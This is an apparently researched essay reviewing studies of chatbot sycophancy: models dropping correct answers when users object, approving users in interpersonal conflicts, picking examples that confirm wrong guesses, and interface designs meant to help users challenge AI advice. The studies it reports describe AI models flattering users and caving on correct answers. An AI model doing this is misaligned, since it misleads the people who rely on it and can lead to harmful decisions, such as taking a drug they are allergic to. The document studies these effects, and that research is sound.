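The calculations assume that the user adopts the AI's last answer, but a more careful user would treat the reply as evidence. Suppose the freer user in the table challenges the AI that is right 95% of the time. If the AI caves on 13.6% of its right answers, only 27% of its switches between a right and a wrong answer are improvements. She would do better to keep the first answer, and would then lose only the time spent on the challenge. If the AI caves on 1%, 84% of those switches are improvements, and she should accept the new answer.

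An AI's replies can therefore be more useful if they help the user tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) makes a similar argument about an AI's expressed confidence. In its signal detection model, a less accurate AI can lead to better decisions than a more accurate one if its confidence better indicates when it is right. But users rarely know an AI's cave rate, and they may not weigh its answers well. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw an AI's two leading answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

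Counting right answers also treats all errors as equally bad. A chatbot that wrongly tells someone with a penicillin allergy that amoxicillin is safe could cause a serious reaction. If it abandons a correct recommendation of amoxicillin for someone without an allergy and suggests another suitable antibiotic, it probably does little harm. With Lee's rates and 95% accuracy, challenging every answer becomes worthwhile once an uncorrected error does more than six times as much harm as a wrongly abandoned answer. But abandoning a correct answer can also cause serious harm, for example if an allergic patient talks the chatbot out of its warning about amoxicillin.

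*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for how strong people's grounds should be before they object, in tests of how well they check an AI's work. The best threshold is higher when most of the answers are right or when false alarms do a lot of harm, and lower when missed errors do.

Challenging the AI also takes time. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, abandons only 1% of its right answers when challenged, and each challenge takes a minute. The reluctant user spends about 13 minutes for each right answer she gains. If she lowers her threshold for challenging, she gains more right answers, but each additional one takes about 42 minutes. That may be well worth it for a prescription but not for a pub quiz.

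### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers who study AI advice usually ask whether people rely on it appropriately. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found no agreed way to measure this. The table gives four common measures. The two relative measures come from Schemmer and colleagues (2023), and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions.

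| Measure | Cases it covers | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | The AI is wrong | The person follows it |
| Under-reliance | The AI is right | The person rejects its advice |
| Relative AI reliance | The person is wrong at first and the AI is right | The person changes to the right answer |
| Relative self-reliance | The person is right at first and the AI is wrong | The person's final answer is still right |

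Thirteen of the 22 experiments measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. Someone who rejects all advice never over-relies, so measuring over-reliance alone can make indiscriminate suspicion look like skill. Peh and colleagues avoid this problem in their own tests by including surprising but true statements alongside the errors and requiring people to leave the true statements alone.

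The relative measures require knowing what a person thought before seeing the advice. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people decided first and then reconsidered, but chatbot users often ask before they have formed a view. The measures also classify advice as either right or wrong, while a chatbot can start with the right answer and switch to a wrong one. A user who challenges a correct answer and then accepts the mistake that replaces it has rejected good advice and followed bad advice in the same conversation.

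Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging each decision by its outcome. If an AI is right in nine out of ten disagreements and a person has no other information, siding with it is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information correctly, and divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from siding with the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from siding with it in the wrong cases.

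Making an AI easier to challenge mainly changes how often people side against it. That can reduce reliance loss for people who defer too much, but increase it for people who already reject too much good advice, as people did in the decisions that Berger and colleagues analysed. To reduce discrimination loss, people have to get better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

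## Does an agreeable AI make people's decisions worse?

A user who talks a chatbot out of a correct answer is harmed only if she then acts on the wrong one. Scripted tests measure how often chatbots give in, but not whether users act on the wrong answer afterward. Experiments with people suggest that an AI's agreement can lead beginners to produce worse work, and can make people who have quarrelled with someone more certain they were right. But an ordinary chatbot, which is fairly agreeable, can still help people more than no advice. None of these experiments followed people who argued an AI out of a correct answer and then made a decision.

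### Beginners repairing faulty programs

The clearest evidence of harm on a task with right answers comes from *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), a study of just 24 undergraduates. The students had to fix four planted errors in each of two machine-learning programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that rated wines. They knew only the basics of machine learning, so they were likely to have some wrong ideas about what needed fixing.

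Each student used an agreeable chatbot for one program and a more corrective one for the other. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's likely misconceptions, which another model had written with access to the solutions. The researchers told only the agreeable chatbot to go along with the student's ideas.

They scored each repaired program on a scale where 0% meant no better than the faulty original and 100% meant as good as a version with every fix. Students improved their programs by an average of 49.3% with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the agreeable one (p = 0.003). The second figure could easily be due to chance, so the agreeable chatbot may not have helped at all. The average gap was about 0.7 times the standard deviation of the students' individual gaps, a fairly large effect. But the size of the gap is very uncertain because there were so few students.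 Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported statistics, is roughly 17 to 72 percentage points.

The students put misconceptions into their questions about equally often with the two chatbots, and they relied on the advice about equally often. But over-reliance took up 47.4% of their time with the agreeable chatbot and 3% with the corrective one. One student asked about a problem the program didn't have, received irrelevant code to fix it, and spent several exchanges trying to make that code run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

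Students also rated how sure they were of 12 statements about each program, before and after using the chatbot. The corrective chatbot weakened their wrong beliefs, while the agreeable one had no clear effect on them. However, the number of statements they judged correctly did not clearly differ between the chatbots, so the benefit was mostly in how confident they were. One student dismissed a correction even though it was accurate, and then rated the chatbot low on reliability.

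When the researchers asked students to compare the two chatbots, 12 had noticed no difference, five had noticed only things like tone, formatting or depth of explanation, and seven described something related to agreeableness. Students rated the chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, although they sensed that their programs had improved more with the corrective one. Some blamed their own questions for the agreeable chatbot's poor advice, and users who do that will probably reword a question before they doubt the answer.

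The contrast between these chatbots is probably larger than most people would meet in everyday use. Few chatbots get a list of the user's misconceptions, so the corrective one was unusually well placed to correct them. The researchers also encouraged students to start from their own hypotheses, because the two chatbots behaved alike when students asked open questions. The students all came from one university and had at most 15 minutes with each chatbot. They never worked without a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether using the agreeable one was worse than using none.

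### Examples that always fit

An AI can strengthen a wrong belief without praising anyone. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to find the rule behind a sequence of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but someone might guess that they go up by two. If the AI then shows her 8-10-12, she will feel surer, even though that sequence fits both her guess and the real rule. If it shows her 2-8-14, which fits only the real rule, she will know that her guess is wrong.

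Batista and Griffiths show that this can mislead even a perfectly rational person. She should update her belief in a hypothesis *h* after seeing an example *d* by Bayes' rule:

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

Examples that come from the real process bring a person closer to the truth over time. If the AI instead picks examples to fit her guess, and she doesn't know it, each one makes her more confident in that guess. Averaged over many such people, the chance of holding the right hypothesis doesn't change, but each of them grows more certain.

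The experiment ran for three rounds with GPT-5.1. When the model chose the sequences without special instructions, 5.9% of participants found the rule. When the sequences came from a fixed list of random even numbers, 29.5% did. With a version told to praise participants enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary model, so the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the flattery. The ordinary model also raised people's confidence about as much as versions told to be sycophantic.

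This was a puzzle in which most people's first guess was too narrow, and the AI ran a game rather than giving advice. A patient who asks about her antibiotic needs facts more than examples. But she could have the same problem if she asks a chatbot for reasons amoxicillin is safe for her and it gives her only those reasons.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Many people ask chatbots for advice about their relationships, where an answer can be harmful without containing any factual error. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, study what they call social sycophancy, in which a model approves of the user's actions, views or self-image. If a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong and the chatbot replies that she did what was right for her, the reply contradicts her statement but still approves of what she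 did. A test that measures only agreement with false claims would miss this approval.

One study compared 11 models with people and reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements about deception, lawbreaking and other harms. The 49% figure looks like the average of these three results, which would make it a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase.

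Three experiments then tested how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a conflict taken from Reddit, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with an approving or disapproving chatbot. The table shows how much the approving replies changed participants' ratings on seven-point scales, compared with the disapproving ones.

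| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In messages to the other person in the conflict, 50% of people apologised or admitted fault after an approving reply, compared with 75% after a disapproving one. A warm tone made no clear difference to how people judged themselves. Whether the reply was labelled as written by a human or an AI also made no clear difference, even though people trusted the same reply more when they thought a human had written it.

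These replies couldn't be compared with a neutral one, because participants tended to read attempts at neutrality as approval. The disapproving replies may therefore have caused some of the effect by making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. The ratings also don't measure whether a decision was right. The imagined conflicts at least have a Reddit verdict, but nobody knows who was at fault in the real ones. Someone whose friend treated her badly may be better off not apologising.

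### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Unlike the studies above, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared an agreeable AI with no AI. In the study, 1,510 US adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included sharing $3 with a stranger, dividing savings between a safe account and shares, and estimating a tax bill. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided at once or chatted for a few minutes with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o.

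About 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the way the participant was leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, and all of them raised more supporting considerations than opposing ones. The ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model.

To see whether this pushed people further in the direction they already leaned, the researchers measured the gap between the average choices of people with opposite leanings. Suppose people who lean towards generosity give the stranger $1.80 on average and people who lean the other way give $0.60, a gap of $1.20. If a chatbot encourages each group's leaning, the first might give $2.10 and the second $0.40, widening the gap to $1.70. If their choices converge instead, to $1.70 and $0.80 for example, the gap shrinks to $0.90.

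Across the 30 tasks, the gap was about 1.03 standard deviations without a chat, and the ordinary chatbot narrowed it by 0.22, or about a fifth. Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82.3% expected the gap to widen. The survey had just asked them whether the chatbot would be sycophantic, which may have drawn their attention to the danger. A second version of the chatbot, told to help participants feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward, left the gap about the same as with no chat.

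People's answers can converge without becoming more accurate. Suppose the correct tax bill is $10,000, and the average estimates are $9,000 in one group and $13,000 in the other. If a chatbot moves these to $14,000 and $15,000, the gap falls from $4,000 to $1,000, but both groups are further from the truth. Tasks such as sharing money with a stranger have no correct answer, so people might converge because they thought of something they had overlooked, or only because the chatbot nudged everyone towards the middle.

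Better evidence comes from the seven tasks that Conlon and Schwardmann class as objective. On these tasks, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chat. This gain is small, but it suggests that the chatbot's information helped accuracy more than its bias towards the user hurt it.

The result is compatible with the harm Bo and colleagues found, because the two experiments made different comparisons. An agreeable chatbot can be better than no advice and worse than a chatbot that corrects people. Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test a chatbot less agreeable than the ordinary one, but their more sycophantic version mentioned fewer facts and gave the right answer less often. Within the conversations, the balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did.

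Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some agreement from an AI and discount it. A user who knows that a chatbot always leans her way learns little from mild encouragement but a lot from a reservation. She will be misled only if the chatbot is more agreeable than she expects. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than less frequent users. Among the students, frequent chatbot users also seemed to lose less from the agreeable chatbot, at least in how well their confidence matched the facts. But frequent users may differ from others in many ways, and most of the students didn't notice which chatbot was agreeable, so any discounting was probably not deliberate.

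### Do people trust an AI that agrees with them?

Chatbots' agreement would do less damage if people distrusted agreeable chatbots, but experiments seem to conflict on whether they do. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted the approving AI 6% to 9% more than the disapproving one, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The results probably differ because people dislike disapproval but gain nothing from more agreement once a chatbot is already agreeable.

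*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found both patterns in one study. The researchers had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Participants rated the version told to put accuracy above agreement lower for respect and satisfaction than the other three. It scored 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. Participants also trusted it less than the ordinary version. But they didn't rate the two deliberately sycophantic versions higher than the ordinary one.

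In separate scripted tests without users, the accurate version was much better at keeping to the right answer under pressure. Because no users were involved, the study doesn't show that people prefer a chatbot after it has given them a wrong answer. Despite the lower ratings, outcomes didn't clearly differ between versions. People changed their opinions about as often with every version, and another 198 people who used the chatbots for feedback on emails ended up with emails of similar quality.

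Naveed and Fain varied agreement and tone together, so people may have disliked the accurate version's tone more than its disagreement. Sun and Wang varied the two separately in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), in which 224 people talked to a chatbot about self-driving cars. The chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. It then either kept presenting both sides or gave only arguments for the participant's side, in either a complimentary or a neutral tone. The table shows how authentic people found each version, out of 7.

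| Tone | Kept presenting both sides | Switched to the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Switching sides made the chatbot seem less sincere when it paid compliments but more sincere when it was neutral. Sun and Wang's analysis links these impressions to trust, though the effects are small. One person who talked to the neutral chatbot thought it agreed because "I was making good points". Several people who talked to the complimentary one compared it to a yes-man or called it disingenuous.

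In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun says that people often recognise excessive flattery but find subtle agreement in a neutral tone much harder to detect. The experiment supports this only in part. People found the neutral chatbot's agreement more authentic, but the paper doesn't report whether they were less likely to notice that it had changed sides. The difference in tone was also slight. People rated the complimentary chatbot 4.97 out of 7 for being complimentary and similar qualities, and the neutral one 4.81.

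Opinions about self-driving cars barely changed overall, and the topic had no right answer for the chatbot to abandon. But if the pattern holds for factual questions, a user may become suspicious of a chatbot that apologizes lavishly as it gives up a correct answer, but not of one that calmly says the evidence supports her view.

### Do people rely on agreement they have argued for?

Suppose the patient with the sinus infection talks a chatbot out of its correct answer that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin, and then takes the drug. Users do object to correct answers, and models sometimes change those answers in response. It is much less clear what people do next, because in most of the experiments above the AI agreed with the user from the start, so nobody had to argue with it.

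The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which an AI's advice repeated some of people's own errors. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, asked 60 people to rank items by how useful they would be for survival, discuss the ranking with GPT-4o, and then submit a final version. On average, people's first top six included 2.2 items that experts would have left out. GPT-4o's recommendations contained about one more wrong item for every four extra wrong items that people started with. The larger the share of a person's errors that GPT-4o repeated, the worse the final ranking tended to be.

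These are correlations, and people and GPT-4o may independently tend to choose some of the same wrong items. The participants may have missed a chance to be corrected, but the researchers didn't record GPT-4o starting with a better ranking and dropping it because someone objected.

People can adopt a wrong answer after talking to an AI, even one that argues against them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. When people never learned whether their answers were right, an AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time. In the experiments where they saw the correct answer after each conversation, an AI with a record of being wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Flattery was the tactic most often associated with successful persuasion.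 People can also accept a wrong answer without a conversation, as Marcoccia and colleagues showed with their film questions, but having one doesn't reliably protect them.

The patient's situation is different because she already believes the wrong answer, so the chatbot doesn't have to persuade her of it. Its agreement matters if it makes her confident enough to take the pills or stops her from asking a pharmacist. But if she sees the chatbot drop its answer after one objection, she might instead decide not to rely on it at all. Several of the students interviewed by Bo and colleagues had seen everyday chatbots contradict themselves to agree, and some treated an eager tone as a warning.

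Some users probably do persuade an AI to agree with them and then rely on its agreement. People who object to a correct answer often start with a wrong belief, and when the agreeable chatbot confirmed the students' wrong beliefs, the students mostly kept them and did worse work. But nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, or how much worse the resulting decisions are than if the AI had kept its original answer.

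An experiment could measure both. People would ask questions of an AI that starts with the right answer, and object in their own words if they disagreed. Each time someone objected, the AI would randomly either keep its answer or give in. The researchers would record the person's final decision, how confident they were, and whether they checked anywhere else. In Huang's records, users objected to about a fifth of correct disputes. If people objected to correct answers at the same rate, 1,000 answers would produce about 200 objections, or 100 for each kind of reply. The AI would also have to start with a wrong answer to some questions, so the researchers could measure the harm done when it keeps a wrong answer.

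## Which interface designs lead to productive challenges?

A challenge is productive if it makes the final decision more likely to be right. An interface can help by making errors easier to notice, giving users questions to ask, changing how the AI replies, or slowing down the final decision. The best-supported design is simply linking to sources, but even with links people accept most wrong answers. Several designs that let people question an AI, or that have the AI question them, have made people agree with it more, including when it was wrong.

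### Explanations and sources

A chatbot could help users notice errors by supplying explanations or sources. Kim and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from a fictional chatbot, which was right four times and wrong four times. The reply contained the answer alone, the answer with a paragraph of explanation, the answer with three links, or the answer with both. Participants could open the links but not search the web. They could write a follow-up question but never saw a reply to it.

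| What the reply contained | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Wanted to follow up on right answers | Wanted to follow up on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67% | 78% | 71% | 65% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | 28% | 28% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% | 34% | 47% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 13% | 26% |

Explanations made people agree with the chatbot more, whether it was right or wrong, and want to ask far fewer questions. Sources made people agree more with its right answers and less with its wrong ones.

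Sources also reduced the number of follow-up questions and shifted them toward wrong answers. When shown the answer alone, people wanted to ask about right answers slightly more often than wrong ones. With sources, they wanted to ask about 47% of the wrong answers and 34% of the right ones. Some of these questions probably came from curiosity rather than doubt, but a designer would want fewer questions overall and a larger share of them about errors.

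Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the chatbot gave a wrong answer with links, people who opened one got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The links were also unusually good, because the researchers used real, relevant, mostly accurate pages. Some participants said that the presence of links made an answer more credible, so citing irrelevant pages could lead people to trust a chatbot more than they should.

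The best combination of sources and explanations depends on how often the AI is right. In this experiment it was right half the time, and people did best with sources alone (53% correct, against 52% with sources and an explanation, 48% with an explanation alone and 45% with neither). If people responded in the same way to an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would get 77% right with both and 71% with sources alone, because explanations also persuade people when the AI is right.

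An explanation can also expose an error if it contradicts itself. In one wrong reply, the chatbot said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and the researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so those questions may have differed in other ways.

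Two other studies had broadly similar results. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared ways of presenting an AI's suggestions to tutors and online participants. Written reasoning increased over-reliance, while highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the evidence behind an AI's advice tended to trust the AI less, while those who used its explanations tended to trust it more. This is a correlation, and people may have used the evidence because they already distrusted the AI.

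### Questions from the AI

Chatbots increasingly ask clarifying questions before they answer. These questions help a chatbot tailor its advice, but they may also make the user less watchful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Each decision came with three firm requirements. The chatbot first asked half the participants two questions about their preferences. Two of each person's three recommendations broke one of the requirements. For example, the chatbot might ask whether someone wanted to install the lock herself, then recommend one that fit her answer but would take two weeks to arrive when she needed it within one.

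| | No clarifying questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Asked for a change (all recommendations) | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

People who had answered questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and saw less need to double-check. Their trust in the chatbot didn't clearly differ.

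Part of the rise in acceptance is harmless because the chatbot followed the preferences it had asked about. People in the other group got a randomly chosen option, so they had more reasons to want a change. The results are weaker on narrower measures. People left 66% of faulty paragraphs alone, up from 57%, and named the fault in 30% of faulty recommendations, down from 38%, but either change could be due to chance.

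The clearer evidence comes from within the group that answered questions. When the fault was in a part of the recommendation the chatbot had asked about, they accepted 60% of recommendations and named the fault 23% of the time. When the fault was elsewhere, they accepted 43% and named it 37% of the time. If a chatbot asks the patient with the sinus infection whether she prefers tablets or liquid, and then recommends amoxicillin tablets, she may feel that it has fully considered which drug she should take. Asking whether she has ever reacted to an antibiotic might have a different effect, because her answer would give the chatbot the fact it needs, but Zheng and colleagues tested only questions about preferences.

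Noticing a fault didn't always lead to an objection, either. Even with nobody to offend, people left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the specific fault. They may have misremembered, or thought the fault too small to bother with.

An AI can also ask questions meant to make the user think about its advice. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested such questions with people choosing meals for someone managing diabetes. For each of 20 choices, participants decided alone, then saw the AI's suggestion, then saw it again with one of six aids. Participants often relied on the AI too much, and when its suggestion was wrong, they gave up 94 of the 203 answers they had first got right.

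With one of the aids, a set of reflective questions from the AI, people became more likely to follow the AI when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. One participant started to favour the other meal after seeing that the AI had mistakenly identified pizza on a plate, the sort of mistake a user can confirm by looking.

This is weak support for reflective questions. Only 18 people used them, and their accuracy didn't clearly improve (p = 0.30). They were also seeing each choice for the third time, which might have helped even without the questions. The paper is also inconsistent about the questions' effects. Another passage describes them as making reliance worse and accuracy better, and the text reports that they reduced trust, but the results table lists that drop under a different aid.

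*A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Danry and colleagues that supports a narrower version of the idea. The system turned its explanations into questions. For example, it asked whether flu follows from a headache, instead of stating that a patient has flu because of a headache. People became better at judging whether the reasoning was logically valid. Such questions can expose a bad inference, but they wouldn't give the patient a missing fact, such as that amoxicillin is a penicillin.

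### Giving users something to ask

An interface can make it easier for users to raise problems they notice. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) let people question an AI's reasoning in detail, which increased their over-reliance on it. The 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They first decided alone, then saw the AI's prediction, which was right 70% of the time, and could change their decision.

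One group saw only the prediction. Another had a dashboard of charts and other explanations. A third had a chatbot that gave the same explanations through a menu of questions, such as which facts had mattered most and what was the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. A variant of this chatbot steered people towards the facts they themselves had relied on. A later version ran on GPT-4 and let people type any question.

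| What people could use | Kept their right answer when the AI was wrong | Switched to the AI's right answer when they were wrong | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Chatbot with a menu | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Chatbot steered by the user's own criteria | 26% | 52% | 64% | 45 minutes |
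| GPT-4 chatbot | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 minutes |

Every interface for exploring the AI's reasoning made people more likely to abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one. People with the GPT-4 chatbot did this most, keeping significantly fewer right answers than people with the dashboard, though not clearly fewer than people with the menu. Final accuracy didn't clearly differ between groups, because the explanations also helped some people accept good advice.

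He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people feel they understand something better than they do. Consistent with this, people who used the GPT-4 chatbot were the worst at identifying which facts the AI had weighted most heavily.

The kind of question an interface offers probably matters too. Every question on the menu concerned how the AI had reached its prediction or what would change it. When a prediction is wrong, an accurate account of how the AI reached it may still sound reasonable. If the patient asks the chatbot why it chose amoxicillin, it can truthfully tell her that the drug works against many of the bacteria that cause sinus infections, without mentioning that it is a penicillin. The reflective questions in the meal study instead drew people's attention to a plate they could see for themselves. But the two studies differ in too many ways to show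 which kind of question works better.

Cancer patients received question prompt sheets on paper, and a chatbot could show a similar list on screen. Kim and colleagues tested something similar in a smaller study. They watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT-4o, first however they liked and then again with a list of suggested follow-ups. The list included a request to explain why the answer might be wrong and the statement "I think you are wrong. Try again".

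The list led people to ask for sources more often but rarely changed their answers. The extra requests were the main reason ChatGPT provided sources in 30 of 47 cases with the list, compared with 17 of 48 without it. People kept their previous answer in 44 of the 47 cases and went from wrong to right in the other three. They became more confident 19 times and less confident eight times, mostly without changing their answers.

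Sixteen people are too few to show whether such a list improves accuracy, but their successes suggest what it should include. Across both rounds, people reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT gave them a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. One person accepted a wrong answer about doubling grains of rice on the squares of a Go board until a source showed that ChatGPT had assumed the wrong board size. Asking for sources is also less risky than saying "I think you are wrong", which can lead a model to drop a correct answer.

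An AI could also invite a specific challenge itself, much as the oncologists in Sydney encouraged questions. For example, a chatbot could end its advice with "Ask me which of your other medicines this could interact with." This is only an analogy, because a chatbot's user needs no reassurance that questions are welcome. The invitation would have to work by pointing her to something worth checking.

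A friendly invitation to challenge an AI could make people rely on it more. In *REL-A.I* (2025), people relied about 30% more on answers that opened with a polite phrase such as "I'm happy to help!" Microsoft's design guidance page, *AI-framed questioning*, recommends placing questions beside an AI's output. It also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with real users.

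Fischer and colleagues' taxonomy is a more systematic source of questions for professionals, such as doctors, who use decision-support software. It covers the data and assumptions behind a recommendation, as well as the alternatives to it. The team discussed the taxonomy with two medical and three educational researchers, who saw it as relevant, but hasn't yet tested whether the questions improve decisions.

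### When the AI holds back

An AI can also decline to advise when it isn't sure. This leaves users with fewer errors to catch, but they may treat the remaining advice differently. Wolczynski measured this with 455 people who made eight financial decisions. For some participants, the AI withheld advice on two of the first six decisions and displayed only "No advice available." Everyone received advice on the last two.

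Among the 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest, acceptance of this later advice rose from 38% to 53% if the AI had sometimes stayed silent. Among the rest, it fell from 73% to 68%. The advice was always sound, so the more confident group benefited from accepting more of it, but the same willingness could have hurt them if the advice had been wrong.

The experiment can't show whether silence helps people catch errors, because the AI made none and stayed silent at random. In the clinical experiment described earlier, silence led people to miss more of the conditions that were present. The wording of the message could matter, but Wolczynski didn't compare different messages. For example, "I can't tell whether this drug is safe after your rash, so ask a pharmacist before taking it" gives a patient the problem and a next step, while "No advice available" gives her neither.

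The AI can show how confident it is. In the meal study, this was the most promising of the six aids. People who saw the AI's confidence beside an estimate of their own confidence became more accurate (p = 0.004) and better at following the AI only when it was right. But the group again had only 18 people, and they were seeing each choice for the third time. The display would do harm if a chatbot were highly confident in a wrong answer, such as recommending amoxicillin to someone with a penicillin allergy.

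### Deciding first, or waiting

Some designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, interrupt the user before she accepts the AI's advice. The interface may require her to record her own answer first, wait for the AI's answer to appear, or request an explanation if she wants one. These designs are meant to make her think the question through instead of accepting the first plausible answer.

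Buçinca and colleagues tested several of these designs in 2021. According to Fischer and colleagues, the designs reduced over-reliance but didn't eliminate it. People also tend to like them less, and Zheng and colleagues note that designs which make people deliberate can get worse ratings even when they reduce over-reliance. A company that judges its chatbot by user satisfaction could therefore drop the design that helps people catch more errors.

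Requiring people to answer before they see the AI's advice offers only limited protection against its errors. Everyone in the loan study decided alone first. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its prediction still abandoned 43% of their correct answers, and people with the GPT-4 chatbot abandoned 89%. The study had no comparison group that skipped the first answer, so it can't show how much deciding first helped.

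Pauses are most annoying when the user doesn't need them. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tried to avoid this by pausing when people's trust in the AI was high. In experiments with laypeople and doctors, both these pauses and arguments against the AI's answer reduced over-reliance. To do the same, a chatbot would have to estimate the user's trust, perhaps from how quickly they accept its answers.

Slowing people down may also make them reject good advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested several measures meant to make people more careful with a language model's advice. The measures reduced over-reliance but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance, and in some contexts people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice. A warning that only makes people doubt every answer more could therefore do harm when the AI is usually right.

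The benefits of even the successful designs might wear off with repeated use. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly evaluated such designs in single sessions. Someone who faces the same five-second pause 20 times a day may spend it looking at something else.

### A separate reviewer

Martha's Rule sends a family's concern to clinicians who didn't make the original decision. An AI interface could do something similar with a button that sends the question to a second model. If the two models disagree, the user learns that at least one is wrong, even if she knew too little to doubt the first answer. If they agree, she may feel surer than she should, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

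The closest designs in the research do only part of this. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) split an AI's evaluation of online listings into two assessments, one based on the photographs and the other on the specifications, so people could see when they conflicted. Both came from the same AI, so neither was an outside check. Fischer and colleagues also describe proposals for an AI that plays devil's advocate, and note that human devil's advocates have improved group decisions. Another system showed physicians the evidence for and against a diagnosis. They valued the chance to reflect and became more confident, but their accuracy barely improved.

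Unlike the hospital's second team under Martha's Rule, a second chatbot also can't examine the patient or change her treatment. It has only what she typed, so if she left out the rash, it will miss the allergy too. A pharmacist who can ask about past reactions and look at her records is much closer to what the rule provides.

### A screen for the amoxicillin question

A designer could combine the better-supported ideas on one screen. Suppose the patient describes her sinus infection to a chatbot and mentions that penicillin once gave her a rash. The chatbot overlooks the rash and recommends amoxicillin.

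The recommendation appears in two sentences, with a link to the drug's official patient leaflet. A button below it is marked "Show me the evidence". Pressing it sends the chatbot a fixed request for the evidence for and against its answer, given everything she has said. The request doesn't suggest another drug or claim that the answer is wrong, because models tend to change their answers more often when a user names an alternative. A small box beside the button lets her add facts or half-remembered details for the chatbot to check, such as other medicines she takes.

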